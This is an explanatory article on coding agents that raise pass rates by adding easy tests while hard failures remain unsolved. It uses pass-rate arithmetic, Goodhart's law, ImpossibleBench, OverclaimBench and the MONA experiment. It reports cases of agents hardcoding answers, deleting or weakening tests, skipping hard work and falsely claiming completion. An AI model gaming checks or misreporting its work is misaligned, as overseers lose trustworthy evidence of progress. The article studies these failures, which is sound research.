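# When coding agents add easy tests and leave the hard failures unsolved

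## What does it mean to add easy tests and leave the hard ones failing?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop with little human input. People often judge its work by how many automated tests there are and how many pass. An agent can improve these numbers by fixing the program so that failing tests pass, or by writing new tests that pass immediately. If it only writes new tests, the numbers rise but the program's hard problems remain unsolved.

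### Tests, agents and dashboards

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. If the two match, the test passes; otherwise it fails. A test can be as short as one line, such as `assert is_prime(7)`, an example from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). This test runs a function for recognising prime numbers on the number 7 and fails unless the function returns true. All the tests for a program make up its test suite, and the pass rate is the number of passing tests divided by the number of tests in the suite at that moment.

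Every test counts the same in that fraction, even though some tests take much more work to pass than others. Suppose a parser, a program that turns text into structured data, reads lists written in square brackets. One test checks that an empty input produces an empty list. Almost any parser passes it, even one written in five minutes. This test is easy, meaning that the current code already passes it or will after a trivial change.

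Another test gives the parser the broken input `[1, [2, 3], [4, [5` and requires it to return the complete parts and report the position of each of the three unclosed brackets. To pass, the parser has to track its nesting depth, record where each list began, and continue sensibly after an error. If the parser works by splitting text at commas, a small patch can't add any of these abilities, and someone has to redesign it. Until then, the test is a hard failure, meaning a failing test that needs substantial work on the program to pass.

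A coding agent runs these tests within what engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for working on code on a user's own machine. The agent software sends the language model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software carries out the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can request hundreds of tool calls before it sends a final message, and the main product is often the code that the agent wrote or edited along the way. With the parser, the model would request a test run, receive the list of failures, edit a file, request another run, and so on.

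In this loop, the command that edits the parser can also create a new test file, so the agent can change both the program and the tests used to judge it unless somebody restricts its access. According to Bolin, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tool calls and writes to the user instead. This doesn't depend on the test results, so the loop can end with twenty new passing tests and the nested-input test still failing.

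The person reviewing an agent's work may have little besides test results to go on. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, argue that agents on long tasks now produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight depends on the test suite alone. Their benchmark has thirty tasks, ranging from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The reference solutions average 19,500 lines, and the tests that the agent can see average 59 per task. Reading 59 results is far easier than reading 19,500 lines of code, and a dashboard that charts the test count and pass rate as the work goes on reduces those results to a couple of numbers.

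Watching such a page is reasonable because tests take little effort to run and their results don't depend on the agent's own account of its work. But a plain count doesn't show which tests are hard, who wrote them, or when.

### The pattern and its two halves

A coding agent shows this pattern when, over some stretch of work, it both fixes few or none of the hard failures it started with and adds only easy tests. A period in which the original failures remain unfixed is a plateau, regardless of how the pass rate changes.

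This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive. The agent may have tried the nested-input test ten times and failed, or it may never have opened the relevant file, and the test results would look the same. "Avoiding" the hard failures is shorthand for these results, and it would be a mistake to infer a preference or a plan without looking at how the agent worked.

Adding easy tests is usually harmless on its own and often useful. A test for empty input that passes today will catch a later edit that breaks how the code handles empty input. Agents seem to write too few tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* covers 4,882 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) from five coding agents. When those pull requests changed code under test, the agents also changed the tests 49.6% of the time. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in the Java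 projects and 27.0% in the Python ones. A team whose tests don't run most of its new code has good reason to ask for more tests, including simple ones.

Some models also write tests routinely. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, when testing is optional. Claude Opus 4.5 created at least one new test file or similar in about 83% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 0.6%, yet they solved nearly the same share of the problems, 74.4% and 71.8%. So the presence of new tests is weak evidence of anything, since it may reflect the model's habits more than the state of the work.

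Leaving hard failures for later is just as easy to defend. A developer with fifty failing tests and one free afternoon will usually start with those that need only a one-line fix. Several failures may share a cause, and the difficult problem is easier to see once the easy ones are fixed. This is common practice rather than a research finding, but few programmers would disagree with it. Some tests also fail because the test itself is wrong, and nobody should try to make the code pass those.

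If an agent is stuck on the hard failures and adds no tests, the pass rate on the dashboard goes flat, which prompts someone to ask why. If it keeps adding easy tests while stuck, the pass rate climbs, because each new passing test raises the average of a suite that still contains failures. The new tests don't damage the program, but they remove the signal that would have led someone to look at the parser.

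Doing the easy work first is a sound policy only if the hard work follows. An agent can reasonably spend a day on empty inputs and stray spaces, but after two months it is clearly no longer following that policy. How long is too long depends on the project, and there is no obvious general threshold.

### Neighbouring behaviours

Suppose the agent adds forty tests to the parser's suite, for inputs such as an empty input, a single number, a list of two numbers, and a list with a space after the comma. Each test may be valid, in that it expects exactly what the specification requires, and each passes because the parser handles that input. The figures on the dashboard are all correct. This distinguishes the pattern from several better-studied behaviours, most of which involve a test result that is itself false or misleading.

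The plainest of these is tampering with the tests. An agent can delete a failing test or weaken it, for instance by changing the nested-input test so that any output passes. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that an assistant had responded to failing tests by deleting the test file and leaving the bug alone. Hardcoding is less visible because the agent leaves the test unchanged and writes code that recognises the test's particular input and returns the expected answer, without solving the general problem. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case in a task that called for a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, where one agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs instead.

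ImpossibleBench measures how often agents resort to such methods. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In their example, the task is to recognise primes, but the altered test passes only if the code classifies 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. No solution that follows both instructions can pass, so they could count every pass as cheating.

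GPT-5, the strongest model in that 2025 study, cheated on 76% of tasks in one version built from realistic multi-file projects and on 2.9% in the corresponding version built from short algorithmic problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others hardcoded the required answer, created objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs.

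All of these methods make a failing test pass without the work the test was meant to require. In the pattern described here, the hard test visibly keeps failing. An agent that left the contradictory test failing and wrote thirty easy tests beside it would have a cheating rate of zero on ImpossibleBench, and rightly so, because leaving that test alone is the correct response. The 76% is therefore evidence that some agents in 2025 would go to considerable lengths for a passing result, but it doesn't measure how often agents pad a suite with easy tests.

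Stopping early is a related but different behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding context resets. An agent that stops early also leaves hard failures unsolved, but it adds no tests to the suite, so the dashboard shows no improvement. The two behaviours can occur together when an agent writes a batch of easy tests and then declares the job finished.

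### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general problem is older than coding agents and is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had chosen monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and begun to use them as policy targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down.

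One of the later cases that Thomas and Uminsky collect comes from English hospitals in the 2000s. Under pressure to meet targets for emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Cancelling operations is the closer parallel to the pattern here. The extra staff were real and emergency patients presumably did get seen sooner, but other patients lost their scheduled operations, which the target didn't cover.

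Thomas and Uminsky also report a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of the ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal. One of their types, called causal, fits easy tests well. In this type, someone changes the proxy, but this doesn't advance the goal because the proxy was never its cause. The pass rate tracks a program's quality as long as it changes because the program was repaired. An easy new test raises the pass rate without changing the program.

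However, Goodhart's law applies only when the measure is a target. If an agent writes easy tests out of habit, and neither its instructions nor its training reward a high pass rate, the dashboard will still mislead readers, but the law doesn't explain why.

Reward hacking is a narrower idea. It means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* takes the term from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and applies it to code, with passing tests as the proxy and a real fix as the goal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats passing tests as a proxy for working code. The ways he lists of cheating on tests include hardcoding solutions and exploiting the tests themselves.

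Whether adding easy tests belongs on that list is debatable, because it depends on the agent's task. A strategy can count as reward hacking without breaking any rule. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which learned to pass its turn forever when passing was an allowed move. Adding forty valid tests of trivial inputs might be a hack in that sense if the user had asked for a parser that handles malformed text, but if the user had asked for more tests, the agent would have done what was asked.

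## How do easy tests change the numbers on a dashboard?

An easy test raises the pass rate because it enlarges the suite without changing the number of failures. With simple arithmetic, you can calculate how many easy tests a given improvement takes and how that compares with fixing the program.

### The pass rate after k added tests

Suppose a project has p passing tests and f failing ones, so N = p + f in all. Its pass rate is p/N. If an agent adds k tests that pass and changes nothing else, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by k:

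pass rate = (p + k)/(N + k)

The failing share is f/(N + k), which is easier to think about. Since f doesn't change, doubling the size of the suite halves the failing share. To find how many added tests bring the pass rate to a target r, set the failing share equal to 1 − r and solve for k:

k = f·r/(1 − r) − p

If 800 of a project's 1,000 tests pass and 200 fail, its pass rate is 80%. The table shows how many easy tests would raise the pass rate to each of three higher levels, and how many fixes would do the same without adding any tests.

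| Target pass rate | Easy tests needed | Failures left after adding them | Fixes needed instead | Failures left after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 99% | 19,000 | 200 | 190 | 10 |

Adding easy tests can't raise the pass rate to 100% while any test still fails, but enough of them can bring it arbitrarily close. Fixing 50 failures and adding 500 easy tests also gives a 90% pass rate, with 1,350 of 1,500 tests passing. Someone who sees only the 90% can't tell whether 100, 150 or 200 failures remain.

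Honest testing can also lower the pass rate. If an agent discovers a bug and writes a test that exposes it, the suite gains a failing test and the pass rate drops from 80% to 79.9%, even though the project is better off for knowing about the bug.

Large numbers of passing tests can hide differences in real work even when no agent wrote the tests. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 120 tasks that each required changes to two or three code repositories. They scored the results with 2,815 target tests, which fail until someone does the requested work, and 22,139 regression tests, which pass from the start and check that existing behaviour survives. They report the two groups separately, which matters because an agent that changed nothing would pass 88.7% of the combined tests.

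Gemini 3.8 Flash made 8.67% of the target tests pass and Claude Opus 5 made 47.18% pass, but if target and regression tests were pooled, their pass rates would be almost the same, at 87.2% and 87.6%. Both rates are lower than if the agents had done nothing, because the agents broke some regression tests, and breaking 1% of those cancels out the gain from passing about 8% of the target tests. The best configuration, GPT-5.6-sol running in Codex CLI, would score 96.9%, although it fully solved only 42.5% of the tasks.

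### What one fix is worth in easy tests

A fix moves one test from failing to passing and leaves the size of the suite alone, so it raises the pass rate by 1/N. The first easy test raises it by (1 − P)/(N + 1), where P is the current pass rate. In the 1,000-test project that is 0.1 percentage points for a fix and 0.02 for an easy test. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate:

one fix ≈ 1/(1 − P) added tests

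At a pass rate of 80%, fixing one failure raises the pass rate about as much as adding 5 easy tests, and at 98% it raises it about as much as adding 50. The exact number is N/(f − 1), where N is the total number of tests and f is the number that fail, which comes to 5.03 at the start of the example. The approximation gets worse when few failures remain, and no number of added tests can match fixing the last one.

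Each added easy test raises the pass rate by less as the rate climbs, which is a point in favour of the metric. In the example, the first 1,000 easy tests raise the rate by ten percentage points, while going from 95% to 99% takes 16,000 more.

Adding an easy test that passes raises a raw count of passing tests by one, the same as fixing a failing test, however many failures the project has.

### When easy tests are the cheaper way up

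Let P be the current pass rate and c the number of easy tests an agent could write with the effort that one fix takes. For a small gain in pass rate, adding easy tests takes less effort than fixing failures when c is greater than 1/(1 − P). When 80% of tests pass, this is true if a fix takes more effort than about five new tests. If the dashboard shows a raw count of passing tests, adding easy tests takes less effort whenever a fix is more work than one new test, which is true of hard failures almost by definition.

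If an agent is working towards a fixed target rate r, the comparison uses r instead of the current rate, and adding easy tests takes less effort than fixing failures when c is greater than 1/(1 − r). Suppose each fix in the example takes as much effort as 30 easy tests, so c is 30. To reach 95%, the agent can write 3,000 easy tests or make 150 fixes, which take as much effort as 4,500 easy tests, so adding tests is less work. To reach 99%, it would need 19,000 easy tests or 190 fixes, which take only as much effort as 5,700 easy tests, so fixing the failures is less work.

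A high target pass rate therefore favours real repairs, but only if the agent plans ahead for it. An agent that always took the step with the largest immediate gain per unit of effort would start by adding 5,000 easy tests, because fixing a failure becomes the more efficient step only once the pass rate reaches about 96.7%.

Some real failures take more effort to fix than others. A failure with a one-line fix may take less effort than a new test, and is then worth fixing at any pass rate. The failures left over will have the highest c, which makes padding most attractive by comparison. If the agent can't fix them at all, c is effectively infinite and only adding tests can raise the pass rate. But this reasoning only compares the effort each option takes, and an agent may have no tendency to look for the easiest one.

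Good data on c is scarce, but *438 Tests in 36 Hours* (Bob, 2026) gives one figure for how long new tests take to write. Bob is an AI agent that works on gptme, an open-source program for running agents, and blogs about the work. By its own account, it wrote 438 tests for eight untested modules in 36 hours, or about twelve an hour, and it called those modules "low-hanging fruit". Some of the tests were fairly involved. One started background jobs from four threads at once to check that no two received the same identifier. Simpler tests would presumably take even less time.

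Wang and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro made 769 requests to the model on one task. It planned changes to two repositories early on, but kept working on one and never changed the other. The average effort per fix has to include failed attempts like this. If one attempt takes as much effort as ten easy tests and one in five attempts succeeds, each fix takes as much effort as 50 easy tests on average, so c is 50.

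The same problem appears in economic theory about how people and firms respond to being scored. The main theorem of *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) is that an evaluator who sees only results can write a scoring rule that encourages a particular kind of effort exactly when the agent can't score as well by putting less effort into something else. If a dashboard shows only the number of passing tests, an agent can score as well with less effort by adding easy tests instead of fixing hard failures, and no bonus or threshold based on that number will change this.

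### What four common measures reward

Besides pass rate and test count, many such dashboards show line coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, or the number of changes merged into the project.

| Measure | Effect of fixing one hard failure | Effect of adding one easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Up by 1/N | Up by (1 − P)/(N + 1) |
| Passing-test count | Up by one | Up by one |
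| Line coverage | Often little change | Up only if the test runs a line that no other test ran |
| Merged changes | Up by one, if merged as its own change | Up by one, if merged as its own change |

Even a count of passing tests depends on what counts as one test. The Servo browser engine project publishes two pass rates for the Web Platform Tests, a large suite that several browser projects share. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* explains that one rate scores each test by the fraction of its subtests (the smaller checks inside it) that pass, while the other gives every test and subtest equal weight. If nine tests in a suite of ten fail and the tenth contains 991 subtests that all pass, the first rate is 10% and the second is about 99%. An agent could raise the second rate a long way by adding small passing checks to a single file.

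The number of tests a project passes can grow much faster in one month than in another. Ladybird (2025), a project building a new browser, gained 3,455 passing subtests in June 2025, and its developers wrote that progress was slowing because they had used up the easy gains. In October it gained 111,431, and its pass rate exceeded 90% for the first time. Apple uses that threshold in deciding which browser engines to allow on iPhones.

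Most of the October increase came from an update to the suite, which added 100,751 subtests. Even if all of them passed, about 10,700 of the gains must have come from older subtests, so the team also made good ordinary progress that month. The developers explained the jump openly, and it was neither padding nor the work of a coding agent. Without that explanation, a reader of the chart might have thought the team had become thirty times as productive since June.

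Line coverage is harder than test count to inflate with near-duplicate tests. Once one test has run the code for empty input, a second test of empty input adds nothing to coverage. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that, in one group of projects, three agents wrote suites averaging 152, 124 and 32 tests, with line coverage of 93.0%, 92.7% and 93.5%. The first agent wrote almost five times as many tests as the third but covered about the same share of lines.

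Agents' new tests often don't increase coverage of their new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that, among agents' pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test changes raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. In many of the remaining Java cases, existing tests already ran every new line. That was rare in Python, where about three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain included new tests that ran other code.

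However, coverage has two weaknesses of its own. The first is that it records whether a line ran, and a line can run without any test checking its result. tianpan.co's *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing*, a blog post from 2026, points out that a test can call a function, discard the answer and still mark every line in the function as covered. (A mutation score, the share of deliberately planted bugs that a suite detects, is meant to catch this.)

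The second weakness, which matters more for hard failures, is that code run by a failing test still counts as covered. The parser's nested-input test runs much of the parser before it fails, so fixing the parser may leave coverage unchanged. If the redesign adds code that no test runs, coverage may fall. A team that watches only coverage therefore gives an agent almost no credit for fixing a hard failure.

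A count of merged changes includes only work that a person or an automated reviewer has accepted, but it gives a one-line tidy-up the same credit as a month-long redesign. It also favours the kinds of change that reviewers accept readily. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from five agents, mostly submitted in the first half of 2025. Reviewers merged 84.0% of routine chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, against 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements.

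These figures don't show that agents pick the easier work, since reviewers may hold documentation to a lower standard, as Pinna and colleagues note. They also don't suggest that tests are an easy way to raise this particular count, because reviewers merged only 61.5% of the pull requests devoted to tests.

People don't always inflate a count once it becomes a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement.

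He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or doing more routine work. The median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes had increased faster than the total. They took this as evidence against gaming, but added that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". The company's developers were people using AI tools, so this is only indirect evidence of how an agent would respond to a similar target.

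The same study has another example of dilution. By its estimates, the number of pull requests per developer that reverse an earlier change rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. So although there were more reversals, their share of all pull requests fell by about a fifth. As He and colleagues caution, growing volume dilutes this share, just as adding tests lowers the failure rate when the number of failures stays the same.

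### The gptme "Bob" loop

In March 2026, a one-member team moved from a pass rate to a count. *Teaching an Agent to Write Its Own Tests* (Bob, 2026), written by the AI agent itself, describes an automated loop for improving the tests of Bob's own code. On each iteration, a separate process running the agent proposed a change and ran the tests. The loop accepted the change only if the score went up.

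The first score was the pass rate, which was already 1.000. With f = 0, the formula gives (p + k)/(N + k) = 1 for any k, so no new test could improve it and the loop would have rejected every proposal. Bob replaced it with a count:

score = min(passing tests/1600, 0.999)

The score started at 0.759, with 1,215 passing tests. Each new passing test added 1/1600, whatever it tested. As the suite gained 384 tests, the score rose through 0.816, 0.862, 0.921 and 0.946 to its cap of 0.999. More tests could no longer raise it, so Bob increased the denominator from 1,600 to 2,000. This lowered the score for the same 1,599 tests to 0.800 and left room for another 400.

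The loop produced none of this rise, because a series of setup faults meant that none of its iterations were accepted during the period. Bob wrote the 384 tests outside the loop while looking for those faults. One fault was that the agent in the loop put its new tests in a folder that the scoring script didn't read, so Bob added an instruction that only tests in the right folder counted.

Bob concluded that an agent "optimizes for the metric, not for what you intended". That fault is weak evidence for this, because the agent had put its tests in a reasonable place and got no credit for them.

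The case is useful because the score explicitly rewarded the number of tests. A trivial test would have raised the score as much as one that took a day to write. But the case isn't evidence that an agent avoided difficult work, because every existing test passed at the start and there were no hard failures to leave unsolved. Bob also had a good reason to want more tests, since some of the code was untested.

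A later post on the same blog, *When 100% Means Nothing* (2026), describes a different response to the same difficulty. Another of the agent's loops had reached 1.000 on a set of programming problems, and the remedy was to switch to a set with harder problems, some of which the model failed. Raising the score then required solving a problem that the model couldn't solve before.

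## Have agents been seen doing this, and what explains it?

Several people have seen coding agents either add easy tests or avoid hard failures, and at least one has seen an agent do both within a single task. None of them tracked both behaviors through a long project and counted how many of the original hard failures stayed unfixed while the agent added easy tests, so the evidence for the full pattern is indirect. The evidence is stronger for the easy tests, which researchers have deliberately elicited and examined across hundreds of runs, than for the avoidance of hard failures, which is known mostly from first-hand reports.

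### Easy tests, then an early finish

Yuqian Fu describes this behaviour in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. Fu had been evaluating large coding agents and training them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Given a task, an agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. It left edge cases untested and never met the real requirement.

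With the parser from earlier, such an agent would test an empty input and a single number, see both tests pass, and finish without trying nested lists. Fu reports that a crude loop forcing the agents to continue improved the results a lot, so they could evidently have done more before stopping.

This is a small-scale version of the pattern: it happens within one task, whereas in the full pattern a list of known failures stays the same for weeks. Fu also reports it from experience rather than from a count of runs.

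Better numbers exist for the easy tests alone. *agentic testing*, a September 2026 post on the programmer Dan Luu's website, reports an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, was asked to write a program for Zstd, a data compression format. Hidden tests checked each result. Only the instruction about testing varied between requests. Each instruction was used in 160 runs, and a control group of 160 runs had no such instruction.

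One instruction was to use test-driven development, which means writing a failing test first and then the code that makes it pass. Agents with this instruction wrote twice as many tests as the control group, but fewer of their programs passed all the hidden tests. They wrote more tests of every kind, including tests that run the whole program, so the extra tests weren't all trivial. However, these agents missed the hard cases more often than the control group did.

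For example, Zstd can split compressed data into four streams and store a small table for finding each one. A demanding test uses four different streams, so a program that mixes them up produces the wrong output. The agents told to use test-driven development were more likely to write tests with four identical, trivial streams, which a program can pass even if it mixes them up. They were also more likely to fail the hidden test of this feature.

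Another common mistake was forgetting to reverse the order of bits between encoding and decoding. The agents' tests often missed it because the test data was a palindrome, which is the same forwards and backwards. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as a risk, derived the expected result independently, and audited its code, but still tested the reversal with a palindrome. That agent wasn't avoiding the hard part, since it wrote a test specifically for it, but the test couldn't detect the mistake.

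The author doesn't know why the instruction had this effect. The same weak stream tests appeared when agents had to use Verus, a tool for proving that programs are correct, and nothing about Verus encourages weak tests. The author warns against relying much on the exact ranking of the instructions. Because the demanding tests were hidden, no agent could leave them visibly failing, so the experiment covers agents adding easy tests but not leaving hard failures unsolved.

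### Hard work left undone

The clearest report of agents avoiding hard work comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin described how the company ran many agents on a single project. At first, all the agents had equal rank. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

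Cursor used locks to stop two agents from taking the same task, but agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then switched to a simpler scheme, in which an agent could read a shared file freely but couldn't write to it if another agent had changed it since that read. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem, and work went on for long periods without progress.

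Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each took one task and worked on it until it was done. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers could run at once, and in one project the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

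This is a company's account of its own work, and Lin doesn't say how many difficult tasks the agents avoided before or after the change. The agents wrote a million lines, but that figure doesn't measure how many hard problems they solved. The small, safe changes may have included easy tests, but Lin doesn't say so. The new arrangement also introduced several changes at once, including a fresh start at every cycle, so it's unclear which of them made the agents take on harder work.

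Single agents skip hard work too. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes months of giving large tasks to Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 consistently left some of the work undone and then claimed to have finished. It typically skipped the parts that were harder or that it was more likely to get wrong. When he asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it usually admitted right away that it hadn't.

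In one of his examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

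Greenblatt also noticed the other half of the pattern, though with less confidence. The models tended to avoid testing whether a finished program worked from end to end. They favored narrow unit tests, which check one small piece of code, and chose ones that were likely to pass. He saw both halves in the same models, but he doesn't describe a project in which both happened while a fixed list of failures stayed unsolved. He adds that he gives agents unusually hard tasks that are difficult to check, and that people who closely supervise an agent on ordinary programming probably see much less of this.

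*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer numbers on skipped work. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent has to review a collection of files, for instance to audit a billing service's code for security problems or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers ran twelve models twenty times on each of five scenarios. One model refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

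In 774 of those runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, so this count is generous to the agents. The prompt also asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

| What the agent reported after leaving files unopened | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
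| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in only 3 of 78. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Opening a file, however, is about the easiest thing an agent can do, so difficulty can't explain why these agents left files unopened. That makes the result only loosely relevant to hard failures. But if agents skip easy work this often, they may also leave a hard failure unattempted for reasons unrelated to how hard it is.

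Serious cases look much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one such case, an agent failed to convert one of a project's tests, deleted it, and said it had converted the tests. The 2% isn't comparable with the OverclaimBench figures, because Zhang counted only severe cases and real sessions include many short and simple requests. None of these figures measures how often agents pad a test suite.

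There is also good evidence of agents doing the opposite and using their own tests to find and fix problems. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from April 2026, Greenblatt reports on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He estimates that his agents completed between 3 and 12 months of useful work on them. He credits a loop in which the agents build a test suite and then spend a long time improving the program against it.

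Even in these projects, the agents often prioritized poorly and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any hard or serious improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them what mattered and nudge them to keep going. On a separate AI research task, they seemed to spend most of their time on small adjustments. But because he kept the loop running, these choices slowed the work but didn't ruin it.

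The two posts are compatible because they concern different kinds of task. Greenblatt saw agents skip work mostly where success was hard to check, and make steady progress where it was easy. Whether a failing test now passes is about as easy to check as anything in programming. If his distinction holds, agents should be more willing to work on a hard failing test than on most other hard problems, and the full pattern should be rarer than his first post might suggest. However, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that agents' attempts at shortcuts cluster on the hardest problems.

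### How training can produce easy tests

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that training alone can teach an agent to write easy tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a language model short Python problems, described in plain language, which it worked through in two steps.

1. It wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. A second language model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem.
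2. It wrote code to solve the problem, with its own tests in view. The score for this step, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of those tests the code passed.

The model received small penalties for writing fewer than ten tests and for long code. Farquhar and colleagues also ran the code against high-quality held-out tests, which the model couldn't see and which didn't affect its reward.

Suppose the problem is to add up the even numbers in a list. The model could write ten varied tests, with negative numbers, repeated numbers and lists of different lengths. Or it could write ten tests whose lists contain only odd numbers, so that the correct answer is always 0. Both sets of tests are correct, but a program that ignores its input and returns 0 passes the second set. With some invented scores, the two choices compare like this:

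| | Varied tests | Tests whose answer is always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total reward | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of held-out tests passed | 60% | 10% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise the total over both steps. When the model chooses its tests, it therefore gets credit for how easy they make the next step:

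ordinary training: choose tests to maximise (reward for tests + expected reward for code)

In the experiment, as in this example, the model learned to write simple tests that were technically correct but didn't cover the problem, and then wrote poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on the held-out tests.

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is to train each step only on its own reward. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. "Myopic" means that training ignores what happens after the current step. "Non-myopic approval" means that an overseer judges in advance how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and that judgement forms part of the reward. For the test-writing step, this gives:

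MONA: choose tests to maximise (reward for tests)

In the example, the easy tests and the varied tests now both earn 1.0, so training favors neither. The model presumably keeps whatever variety its tests had before training. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same rewards. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both groups tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

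Even with MONA, a model can still hardcode the expected answers in the second step, because this takes only one step. MONA also requires that the overseer's judgement not depend on how things later turn out. In a related experiment with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by letting a fixed copy of the model complete the task, and the unwanted strategy came back. If an overseer rated tests by how many of them the finished code passed, the incentive to write easy ones would presumably return too.

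A drawback is that a model trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems and advise developers to monitor for reward hacking instead.

The experiment is also quite different from a real software project. The problems were short, and there was no list of old failures for the model to leave unsolved. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned. They designed the setting to produce this kind of behaviour under controlled conditions. The experiment shows that rewards like these can teach a model to write easy tests, but it doesn't show that today's agents learned the habit this way.

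### Possible explanations

In his Redwood Research post on misalignment, Greenblatt suspects that training had a similar effect on the models he used. He guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail. He also guesses that models came to associate failing tests with low reward, which would explain a preference for narrow tests that are likely to pass. Both guesses fit the MONA result, but outsiders can't see how companies reward their models, and Greenblatt acknowledges that part of the problem may be poor judgement about testing.

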